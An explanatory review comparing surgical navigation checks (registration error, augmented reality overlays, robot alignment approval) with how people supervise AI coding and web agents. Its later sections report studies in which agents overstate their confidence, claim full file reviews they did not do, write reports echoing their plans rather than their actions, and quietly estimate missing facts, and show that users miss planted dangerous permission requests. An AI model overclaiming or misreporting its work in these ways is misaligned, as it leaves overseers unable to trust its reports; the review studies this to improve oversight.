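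The last row matters most for safety. If a headband carrying all the markers slides 5 mm between the scan and the operation, the software finds a shift that is wrong by 5 mm and the markers fit as well as before. Every target is then 5 mm off, in addition to the random error. In *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?*, Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues (2021) added a shared error to all the markers in about 200 simulated registrations, and the average TRE rose while FRE stayed similar. They note that a badly calibrated pointer would have this effect in practice, because it adds the same error to every marker it touches.

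### Why a low FRE is no reassurance

Mean FRE² and mean TRE² are both proportional to mean FLE², so equipment with a high average FRE will also have a high average TRE. A surgeon, however, sees one FRE for one patient. *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated* (Fitzpatrick, 2009) proves that for a given system this single value carries no information about the TRE. The proof is to first order, meaning that it treats the errors as small, and it assumes that they are normally distributed. The course page adds that the errors must be independent from one marker to the next.

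The counting argument above suggests why. The software absorbs part of the error by turning and shifting the scan, and this misalignment causes the TRE. The rest of the error remains as FRE. When the errors are normally distributed, independent and equally large in every direction, the two parts are statistically independent, so a small FRE is no evidence of a small TRE.

Fitzpatrick also tested the result without the approximation. In a simulation with four markers on top of the head, a target near the base of the skull and an FLE of 1 mm, the correlation between FRE and TRE across 100,000 registrations was 0.004. He suspects that people believe in a correlation because they pool results from systems with different levels of FLE. Poor systems have high values of both errors and good systems have low values of both, so the pooled results show a correlation even though there is none within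 any one system. He advises surgeons never to cut closer to an artery just because today's FRE is lower than usual.

A very high FRE, however, can mean that a marker has moved, that someone has matched the wrong points or that the system is broken, and Fitzpatrick recommends treating it as a warning. The proof does not cover these faults because they are not small random errors. The absence of a very high FRE does not establish accuracy, since a slip shared by all the markers would not produce one.

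Some systems highlight the marker with the largest misfit, which encourages surgeons to remove it. In Fitzpatrick's simulations, removing this marker lowered the average FRE but raised the average TRE. If the marker has not moved, the surgeon has discarded a valid measurement. A small misfit at one marker does not indicate accuracy either. A marker far from the others strongly affects the rotation, so the alignment fits it closely, including any error in its measured position. Fitzpatrick and West found that registration is generally least accurate near the markers that fit best.

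### Displayed and measured accuracy in eleven patients

The proof concerns idealised errors, so measurements in patients are a useful test. *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration* (Mongen and Willems, 2019) reports measurements from eleven people having brain surgery at two Dutch hospitals. The day before surgery, staff stuck five to seven markers on the scalp and one more, the target marker, near the expected opening. In the operating room, the team registered each patient twice, first by surface matching, the skin-based method the Boston surgeons used, and then with the adhesive markers. After each registration, they touched the target marker, which neither method had used, and calculated how far its displayed position was from its position on the scan.

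The average target registration error (TRE) was 2.49 mm with adhesive markers and 5.35 mm with surface matching, which was less accurate in every patient. One of the three navigation systems had a feature meant to improve the surface match using additional points collected by the surgeon. The team tried it in four patients, and the error increased in all four, by an average of 1 mm.

The other two systems displayed their own estimate of accuracy after registration with markers. Across the seven patients concerned, this estimate did not correlate with the measured TRE (R² = 0.04, p = 0.67). Seven patients are too few to rule out even a fairly strong correlation, so this finding is weak on its own. It is more credible because it agrees with the theory and with several earlier studies that Mongen and Willems cite. The evidence comparing the two methods is much stronger, because each patient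 had both and the difference was large.

The target marker was an imperfect test too. It sat on skin, which moves slightly, and its error is a poor guide to the error at a tumour several centimetres below. Mongen and Willems nevertheless conclude that the only sensible check is to touch several landmarks. They warn against the common shortcut of running the pointer over the scalp to see whether it stays on the surface in the image. If the scan has slid sideways along the forehead, the pointer will still appear to touch skin.

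### Displays that show uncertainty by location

The TRE formula can describe how error varies from place to place, which a single number cannot. For a given arrangement of markers, the points with equal expected error form an ellipsoid around the markers' centre, so software could draw the region in which the expected error stays below, say, 2 mm. *Visual display for surgical targeting* describes a display that uses a more general version of the calculation to draw one ellipse around the instrument's tip and another around the target. Each ellipse marks the area that should contain the true position 95% of the time, so a surgeon can see that the displayed positions are less certain at the target than at the skin.

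The size of the ellipses depends on the FLE, which Fitzpatrick estimates by registering many times with the same equipment, averaging FRE² and multiplying by *N*/(*N* − 2). An ellipse based on the current patient's FRE would repeat the original mistake in a more persuasive form. *Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* notes that researchers usually test these predictions in simulations that satisfy every assumption about the noise, while real errors may not. The ellipses describe only registration error, so they would not grow if the brain sank or the markers slipped together.

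Better information may not lead to better decisions, and there is little evidence on the question. Thompson and colleagues built a game in which students registered an image, chose a safety margin and destroyed a simulated tumour. Students scored best when the game showed them the actual TRE, which no surgeon would know. When it showed them only the expected FLE, they tended to choose margins that were too small. With only 100 simulated treatments, none of the differences was statistically significant. Thompson and colleagues suggest that graphics might work better than numbers, for example an outline of the anatomy that is visibly misaligned with the patient, though judging such an outline by eye also has limits.

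### Programmers who trusted passing checks

People who supervise coding agents also see a proxy signal, usually a message that the tests have passed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, examined how 36 people with at least basic skill in Python responded to it. Each participant completed six short tasks in two rounds of three, using a coding agent to write a function such as one that adds up members' charges. Every round contained one task of each type, in an order that varied between participants:

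- In the no-defect condition, the agent's code was correct and passed the checks provided.
- In the silent-defect condition, the code broke a less obvious requirement but still passed.
- In the visible-failure condition, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem.

Participants could not see what the checks contained, but their work had to pass them before they could submit it. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples, reread the requirements and question the agent, so the evidence they needed was available to them in every silent-defect task.

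Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same for fixed and missed defects (4.30 and 4.12 in the first round, 4.22 and 3.94 in the second). Confidence did not fall significantly after participants saw their first-round results.

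Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got towards finding the defect.

| Outcome of the silent-defect task | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the provided checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
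| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few participants skipped checking altogether. The most common failure was running a check that could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

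Inattention therefore explains only part of the result. Skill also seems to have mattered. Self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Some participants deferred to the checks despite the warning. One said of the provided checks and their own test cases that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

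Other signals distinguished success from failure better than confidence did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they recognised and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. They also typed for a smaller share of the time when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked helped too, but only when compared with their own usual rating. Eye movements and heart measurements were not reliable.

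A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This comparison is fragile because the 11 tasks came from only six people, each of whom had the same order in both rounds, and one more fix would have doubled the 9%. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than on those before it.

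Learning over the session may have been more durable. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to make additional checks, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results more often. By then they had seen their first results and had more practice, so the study does not show which of these helped.

The 39% is not a reliable estimate of how often programmers catch agents' mistakes at work. Participants fixed nine of 12 defects in the billing task but one of 12 in a task about overlapping classes, so a different choice of defects would have given a different total. The tasks were short, the researchers planted the errors, and some participants said the low stakes gave them little reason to check carefully. Participants were highly confident whether or not they had caught the defect, and this finding depends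 less on the mix of tasks.

### Whether agents can predict their own success

A supervisor could check more selectively if the agent gave a trustworthy estimate of its own success. The estimate should be calibrated, so that tasks given 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time, and it should discriminate, so that successes receive higher confidence than failures. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

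*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found neither property in three models working on 100 programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote a solution, then another copy reviewed it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
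| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The reviewer was less overconfident when asked to look for bugs than when asked whether the solution was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so it was no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad solutions, but with 100 tasks the improvement could be due to chance.

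Newer models complete far more tasks but still have trouble recognising their own mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the one before. The agents completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests but only 51% of the sequences on average. They submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. A request that followed an unnoticed mistake failed about twice as often. Models asked to judge whether finished code was correct were right 53% of the time.

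After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent that verification had failed, without saying why, and let it try one repair. This raised the share of completed sequences from 51% to 59%. The agents could fix some mistakes once they were told that a mistake existed, much as participants in *Looks Fine to Me* responded well to a visible failure. But the repairs also broke previously working features in a few more sequences.

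Results are more encouraging for research tasks. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five open-weight models state their confidence at every step while they searched the web for answers to difficult questions. At the last step the average AUROC was 0.85, so the models usually gave their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. Halfway through, it was no more than 0.60. The models often abandoned one line of search for another, which made their earlier confidence irrelevant. Confidence at the halfway point was more informative in programming tasks, where early actions have lasting effects. The AUROC there was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested.

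The models were still badly overconfident. Halfway through the research tasks, their average confidence was 77%, while 31% of the runs succeeded. Final confidence was lower, but a high value was still a poor reason to skip review. A supervisor who reviewed only the runs that ended with confidence below 80% would find that 95% of them had failed, but would miss more than half of all failures.

Li's results may differ from those of Kaddour and colleagues because of who gave the estimate. In Li's experiments the agent rated its own run, with everything it had found still in its context, whereas Kaddour's reviewers saw a finished solution by another copy of the model and could not run code. The tasks and models also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how useful an agent's final confidence would be on a typical software project.

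Training can improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model according to

*reward = 1 − (c − Y)²*

where *c* is the confidence it stated, from 0 to 1, and *Y* is 1 if the task eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average this reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success, so exaggeration does not pay. In simulated household tasks, the average gap between confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, leave the agent as it is and train a separate, simple model on confidence signals from the whole run, which improved both calibration and discrimination on eight benchmarks.

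Hathidara's trained agent had mostly learned which tasks were hard. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. The same distinction explains why FRE and TRE seem to correlate when data from good and poor navigation systems are pooled, but not within any one system. A supervisor deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work needs to distinguish successful from failed attempts at that same task.

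Most agents give no percentage and just report that the work is done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which 12 models had to review every file in a project. In 68% of runs the agent did not read all the files, and in 80% of those incomplete runs it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. Overstated success accounted for 69% of the 339 false or unsupported claims in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), though that collection includes only claims that a user challenged and the agent then withdrew.

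### How closely passing tests resemble a good fit

Passing tests and a low FRE mislead for partly the same reason. Registration software adjusts the scan until the markers fit, and a coding agent changes its code until its tests pass. Both results come from the points the process was already trying to satisfy, while the supervisor cares about other points. If an agent's own tests share its misunderstanding of the request, they can pass despite the error, just as FRE can stay low when all the markers have shifted together. A failed test, like a very high FRE, is still a good reason to stop.

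The resemblance is weaker for estimating the remaining risk. A surgeon's team that knows its usual FLE and the position of the markers can calculate the expected error at the tumour, and that error changes gradually from one point to the next. Software has no such formula because there is no general measure of distance between tested and untested inputs. In the task about overlapping classes, the faulty code merged two classes when one ended exactly when the next began, even though it could handle classes a minute apart correctly.

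Fitzpatrick's proof also applies to a particular kind of noise, whereas the information in a test depends on who wrote it and what it covers. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents' own tests barely reduced mistakes, which is close to his result in practice, but they observed ten agents, and better tests could reduce mistakes more. A test that a user writes for a neglected requirement can be strong evidence, as the refund example shows.

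The remedy that carries over best is to check the result against something that wasn't used to produce it. Mongen and Willems could measure the real error because they left one marker out of the registration. A user can likewise withhold one or two worked examples from the agent and test the finished code on them. Distance from the target helps a surgeon choose a landmark, since nearer ones are generally more informative, but a user has to work out which requirement the agent most likely got wrong. Most of the unsuccessful checks in *Looks Fine to Me* fell short at that step.

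## Augmented reality overlays and what surgeons miss

An outdated scan or a poor registration misleads the surgeon by showing the instrument in the wrong place, but accurate guidance can also contribute to an error if it takes the surgeon's attention away from something else that matters. This worry applies most to augmented reality overlays, which add guidance to the surgeon's live view. In sinus surgery, for example, software can draw the outline of the carotid artery over the video from the endoscope, a thin camera inserted through the nose. The surgeon no longer has to look back and forth between the patient and a second screen, but the outlines share the picture with everything else the surgeon has to notice, such as bleeding, unusual anatomy or an object left behind.

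### A screw in plain view

To measure this effect, Dixon, Daly and colleagues (2013), in *Surgeons blinded by enhanced navigation*, asked 32 surgeons and trainees to steer an endoscope to a target point in a cadaver. They randomly gave 17 of them the ordinary video and 15 the same video with anatomical outlines drawn over it. Near the target were a screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus, a critical complication. Nobody had mentioned either to the participants. According to a review by Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, the researchers found out who had seen them by asking each participant four questions after the task. These started with whether they had noticed anything unusual and became as specific as whether they had noticed a screw.

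| | Standard view | Overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the screw | 7 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Noticed the optic nerve | 7 of 17 | 0 of 15 |
| Noticed at least one of them | 12 of 17 | 1 of 15 |
| Median distance from the target | 4.13 mm | 2.10 mm |

The overlay halved the typical distance from the target, but 14 of the 15 people who used it saw neither the screw nor the nerve. Only four of the 32 participants mentioned anything unusual in reply to the open question, so the higher counts depend on direct questions. Those questions may have led some people to report a screw they had barely noticed. But both groups answered the same questions, so prompting is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

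Psychologists use the term inattentional blindness for this kind of failure, in which people concentrating on one thing don't notice a fully visible but unexpected object. In the best-known demonstration, people count the passes in a basketball video, and about half miss a person in a gorilla suit who walks through the scene. Hults and colleagues describe a version in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it.

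Inattentional blindness differs from the inattention of a tired or bored supervisor, because the person is working hard and may even be looking at the right spot. It also differs from deferring to a machine. The outlines in Dixon's experiment gave no information about the screw, so participants had no wrong advice to follow.

### The overlay or the workload

A later experiment in the same journal, which Hults and colleagues also review, found no effect of the overlay. The 73 surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of an operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid one. A swab was visible at the edge of the picture and a suture in the centre. Some participants also had to count the movements of two instruments.

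Most people missed the swab with or without an overlay. Seven of 24 saw it with no overlay, seven of 24 with the wireframe and five of 25 with the solid version. Only three of the 39 people doing the counting task saw the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who were not. About 90% of both groups saw the suture, so the heavier workload mainly affected what people noticed at the edge of the picture.

The paper on this experiment suggests that Dixon's overlay users had more to do, because they had to keep the tracked probe and its reference frame in the tracking camera's view while finding the target. If so, some of the harm came from handling the equipment. But Dixon's participants also used the overlay's outlines to steer, while people watching a video didn't need them, and an overlay may take up little attention until someone depends on it. The groups were also small enough that a moderate effect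 could have gone undetected.

In a second experiment in 2014, Dixon's group gave all 50 participants navigation, drawn over the endoscope view for half and shown on a second monitor for the other half. Eight of 25 noticed the screw with the overlay, compared with 15 of 25 with the second monitor. An exact test on these counts gives *p* = 0.09, so the result is suggestive at best. Almost nobody in either group saw the optic nerve. Unlike in the first experiment, the overlay did not improve accuracy, perhaps because both groups had the same information. The benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from having the information rather than from seeing it on top of the video.

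In an experiment by Marcus and others (2015), moving guidance to a separate screen did not help people notice an unexpected object, a surgical clip. Fifty medical students and junior doctors, in groups of ten, searched a model head for an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Nine of the ten people without guidance noticed the clip. Four of ten noticed it with guidance on a separate screen, as did two, four and four of ten with three kinds of overlay. The groups were too small to rank the displays, but the gap between no guidance and any guidance is large. Following guidance seems to take attention wherever it appears, and placing it over the view may increase that demand.

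### An overlay with no alignment error

An overlay is never perfectly aligned with a real patient's anatomy, so a surgeon who does badly with one may have followed a misplaced outline, or may have struggled to see past an accurate one. The randomised trial *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019) ruled out misplaced outlines by using a simulator, where the computer generates the anatomy and can draw an overlay that matches it exactly.

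Thirty-six experienced surgeons each performed a simulated keyhole gallbladder removal as a baseline. The researchers then assigned each surgeon to the perfect overlay, an image of the anatomy beside the surgical view, or no guidance, and each surgeon operated three more times. The image at the side did not line up with the surgeon's view.

Surgeons with either kind of guidance caused significantly fewer perforations and serious complications than surgeons without it. The side-image group caused significantly fewer than the overlay group, and moved their instruments the least of the three groups. The overlay group took the longest to clear the area around the gallbladder's duct and artery, which the surgeon must identify before cutting. They also found their display significantly more distracting than the side-image group found theirs.

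The overlay was perfectly aligned, so misalignment cannot explain why it did worse than the side image, and better registration would not remove this disadvantage. In practice, distraction and misalignment probably add up, because the outlines in a real overlay are also somewhat out of place.

The trial does not show exactly what caused the distraction. The two displays differed in alignment as well as position, and surgeons who had to work out for themselves how the side image related to the patient may have studied the anatomy more closely. The trial measured complications, movement, time and workload, but not whether surgeons overlooked something unexpected. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery*, a review, interprets the result as inattentional blindness, which goes further than those measures allow. Its suggestion to show guidance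 near the surgical view, in the correct orientation but not drawn on top, is better supported.

Some evidence also favours overlays, at least for finding a hidden target. In *The value of Augmented Reality in surgery* (Ramalhinho, Yoo and colleagues, 2023), 12 surgeons and 12 people with an engineering background tried to touch a silicone liver at the point nearest to a virtual tumour. For tumours away from the liver's edge, the surgeons' median error was 25.8 mm without guidance and 9.2 mm with an overlay. Most participants preferred the overlay to an aligned model on a separate screen.

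This setting favoured the overlay in two ways. The silicone liver kept its shape, whereas a real liver deforms when the surgical team inflates the abdomen with gas. Ramalhinho and colleagues also used the same registration to draw the overlay and to score the answers, so a registration error would not have counted against the overlay. The task was only to find tumours, so the result does not show what else the participants might have missed. A surgeon could reasonably want an overlay while deciding where to cut and a clear view while cutting. In Marcus's experiment, however, only four of ten people noticed the clip when using an overlay that was available on demand, so being able to switch an overlay off does not guarantee that people will notice what else is in view.

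### What survives the objections

Hults and colleagues argue that most of the medical research does not isolate inattentional blindness. They reviewed 14 papers and found at least one problem in each that leaves the cause of the misses unclear. In their view, a proper test must use an entirely unexpected object, set a main task that people can do without detecting the object, and measure directly whether they noticed it.

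The most common problem was that studies used several unexpected objects. Someone who has spotted a screw may start looking for other oddities, so the next one is no longer unexpected. Any miss after that point reflects divided attention, in which a person deliberately watches for two things at once and does both less well. It is also hard to make realistic problems unexpected, because radiologists know that a lung scan may reveal an unrelated tumour, and surgeons know that anatomy varies.

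The problem of multiple objects barely weakens Dixon's first experiment. Twelve people in the control group noticed at least one of the two findings, and the first one each person noticed was still unexpected. The separate counts add up to 14, so only two people noticed both. The comparison between 12 of 17 and 1 of 15 therefore measures how many people noticed a first unexpected object, although everyone had two chances. The scoring is a more serious weakness, because it is unclear which of the four questions determined whether a person was counted as noticing.

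Surgeons who concentrate on a demanding task can miss important things in plain view, and in Dixon's randomised comparison the overlay made this much more likely. This finding matters in practice even if the cause was divided attention, because a patient would still be left with a forgotten screw.

The remedy depends on the cause. Measures of vigilance and attention predict how well people perform when they divide their attention, so selection or training might reduce errors from divided attention. But a meta-analysis of 38 articles found little sign that standard tests of cognitive ability predict who will notice unexpected objects. Hults and colleagues suggest that to catch such objects, hospitals would need a second reviewer with a different task or different expectations, who might be looking for what the first reviewer had no reason to consider.

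### Checking an agent's work through its trace

An agent's trace also shows the person in charge only part of a situation. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people use traces to find an agent's errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, only one of nine completed attempts at the pizza order failed, because the participant believed the log's wrong count of items in the cart. Failures were more common in the other tasks. Five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes failed, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the right part of the page.

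Ten of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices also failed. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants realised this, one of whom happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." This case fits automation bias better than inattentional blindness, because the participant saw the warning sign and dismissed it.

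For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before, whether the agent's finished answers were correct. The flowchart showed the agent's main steps in order. The citation summary was a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with ticks beside those the agent had met.

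| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The 39% and 65% figures represent 9 and 15 of 23 judgements. Each summary was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. People who used the specification took longer and consulted the full trace more often, and this extra effort may have helped as much as the format.

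Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement because it shows that the agent visited the right website but not that it misread the price there. Another participant complained that the citations made people follow the agent's line of thought: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

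### Faster and more confident

The third study tested an interface that combined the best features of the summaries. The interface placed the requirements and assumptions below the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshot. Every requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

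| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The accuracy figures correspond to 35 and 37 of 48 judgements. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two additional correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. The new interface therefore helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more errors.

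With only 12 participants, even the gain in speed is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval includes no effect. The interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero. Participants could also use a browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which probably made the two interfaces look more alike than they would in everyday use.

The ticks may explain the higher confidence. The researchers assigned them according to the trace, so a requirement received a green tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Users who saw a row of ticks were seeing the agent's own claims in a more convincing form. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Dissanayake and colleagues found similar confidence in programmers who missed silent defects.

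The agent ran on GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third, and current models are far more capable. They probably make fewer mistakes of the kind participants missed, such as failing to scroll down a page. Supervising them would not necessarily be easier, because rarer and subtler errors are harder to find. The studies are better evidence about how people read a trace than about how often today's agents fail.

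### What a trace leaves out

Many users read only the agent's final report, which contains much less than the log of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The software around the agent, not the agent itself, records these logs. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the type of each action.

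Any summary has to leave things out, but supervisors should be concerned that these numbers were about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction. A sparse report therefore doesn't indicate that something went wrong. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. This is a problem for users who accept an answer because the process sounds reasonable, since the description may be least accurate when the agent has changed course.

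Better displays of the log can help. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's recorded actions as a branching tree. Twenty people each answered ten multiple-choice questions about real sessions, five with the tree and five with the agent's ordinary log. With the tree, they answered 95% correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log.

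This result seems to contradict the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, but the tasks were different. The questions told participants what to look for, such as the location or cause of an error, whereas a person checking an agent's work does not know whether there is an error. A clear display can make a question much easier to answer without making anyone more likely to ask it. VibeTrace also marks failed steps in red, which helps with errors the software can detect, but it would not mark an invented ticket price, because no step failed.

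### How closely a trace resembles an overlay

Both displays draw attention to some information and away from the rest. A surgeon follows the outlines to the target and misses the screw, just as a user follows the agent's steps to its answer and misses the assumption about where the family lives. Both may feel they have looked carefully, because they did look carefully at what the display emphasised.

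The analogy is only partial, because an overlay covers part of a live view, while a trace may be the only view the supervisor has. Dixon's participants could have noticed the screw by paying attention to the video. But if an agent's log lists three items and the cart contains two, a user can study every word of the log without learning of the discrepancy. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem, in which users must either rely on a report that may be inaccurate or inspect the trace themselves.

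The displays also failed in different ways. Dixon's overlay was accurate, but people missed something it did not mark. The ticks in the third agent study were sometimes false, so they were more like an outline drawn in the wrong place. People judging whether an answer is correct already expect that it may be wrong, so most of their misses do not meet the definition of inattentional blindness. A closer parallel to Dixon's study would be an agent that completes its task correctly but also does something unrelated and harmful, such as sharing a private file. Neither Grunde-McLaughlin's studies nor Yan's tested whether a user absorbed in checking the answer would notice that.

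### Designing displays that leave room for surprises

The surgical trials favour putting guidance beside the view, and the cart example suggests doing the same for agents. An interface could show the actual cart next to the agent's claim about it, so the user sees any difference without searching for it. This matters most at the end of a task and when an agent asks for approval. If there is no live view, the interface can show a tool's recorded output instead of the agent's description of it.

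A tick should mean that something other than the agent has checked the requirement, such as ordinary software that counts the items in a cart. If only the agent has checked it, the interface should label the result as the agent's report. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants also valued the list of assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. *Babysitting AI Agents* proposes organising the display around the user's "mandate" (how the user expects the agent to carry out the task) and flagging departures from it. A list of requirements still depends on someone thinking of the right ones, so a second reviewer with a different task could be useful here too. One person could check the answer while another checks only which files and accounts the agent touched.

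Developers also need to test whether displays cause people to miss things. Dixon's overlay improved accuracy, most of Ramalhinho's participants preferred the one they used, and the new agent interface made people faster and more confident. None of these measures would show whether someone had overlooked a screw. A more useful test is to plant a problem that the display does not highlight and count how many people find it with and without the display.

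## Approving an alignment before the robot moves

When navigation guides a robot instead of a surgeon's hand, a person may have to accept the alignment before the robot acts on it. In one arrangement, software matches a CT scan to an X-ray from the operating room and draws the result over the X-ray. The person compares the drawn bone with the bone in the X-ray and accepts or rejects the match. Cho and colleagues report in their review of robotic surgery that current robots typically carry out their plans without independently checking the alignment, so they will act on any wrong alignment the person accepts.

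2D/3D registration matches a flat image to a three-dimensional scan, and the result is hard to judge by eye. A single X-ray flattens depth, so a vertebra can be somewhat nearer the X-ray source than the software calculated and still cast almost the same outline.

### How well people judge an alignment

The Johns Hopkins University group behind the review has tested people on this task several times. In a 2023 experiment, it compared ways of drawing the alignment. Participants could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not reliably enough for their approval to serve as a safety check. A 2025 experiment on the pelvis had a similar result, and the review concludes that better visualisation alone cannot make this kind of verification dependable.

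People in such experiments usually sit in an office, where a wrong answer has no consequences, so they may take less care than they would in surgery. *Feeling the Stakes*, by Cho, Wu and colleagues, tested whether realistic surroundings would make a difference. Twenty-one university volunteers practised on six cases in an office, then were randomly assigned to judge six more either there or in a mock operating room. The mock room contained a draped model of a patient and a robot arm holding a thin metal wire. Whenever a participant there accepted an alignment, the robot moved as if to insert a needle into the vertebra. In the office, participants saw only a message on the screen.

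| | Office | Mock operating room |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 70% | 73% |
| Sensitivity | 57% | 70% |
| Specificity | 83% | 77% |
| Average click count | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.5 |

Sensitivity here means the share of wrong alignments that people rejected, and specificity means the share of sound alignments that they accepted. The paper defines neither term for this task, but these are the natural readings for a check meant to catch errors.

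Participants in the mock room clicked about twice as much, felt that their decisions mattered more and reported a larger increase in workload, but they were not significantly more accurate. They rejected more of both the wrong and the sound alignments, though neither difference was significant. This pattern could mean that they were more cautious but no better at telling the two apart.

The study is too small to show that realism has no effect on accuracy. Each group had nine people after three were excluded because their description of the room did not match the one they had been in. The published averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy from about 14 percentage points worse in the mock room to 20 points better. The findings on clicks and workload are also tentative, because the study compared the groups on 12 measures and none of the four significant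 differences would remain significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. The participants were 24 years old on average and were not surgeons, who know the anatomy and might do better.

Software has not solved the problem either. The review describes an automated check from 2015 that failed in over 6% of cases in the one application it was built for, and its assumptions do not hold in other settings. That rate can't be compared with the human error rates above because the cases were different. A person and an automated check could still work well together if they missed different errors.

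### Permission requests

The user of an AI agent makes a similar decision when the agent asks for permission. The agent proposes a tool call, such as a command that deletes a folder, and the software pauses until the user allows or refuses it. Many products also let the user allow all future commands of the same kind. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Anthropic's coding agent originally asked, by default, before running any command or changing any file, and that this led to approval fatigue.

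Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This does not show that they are careless, because even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe. A better measure of their care is how many dangerous commands they stop.

Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used the agent in a test environment. They knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

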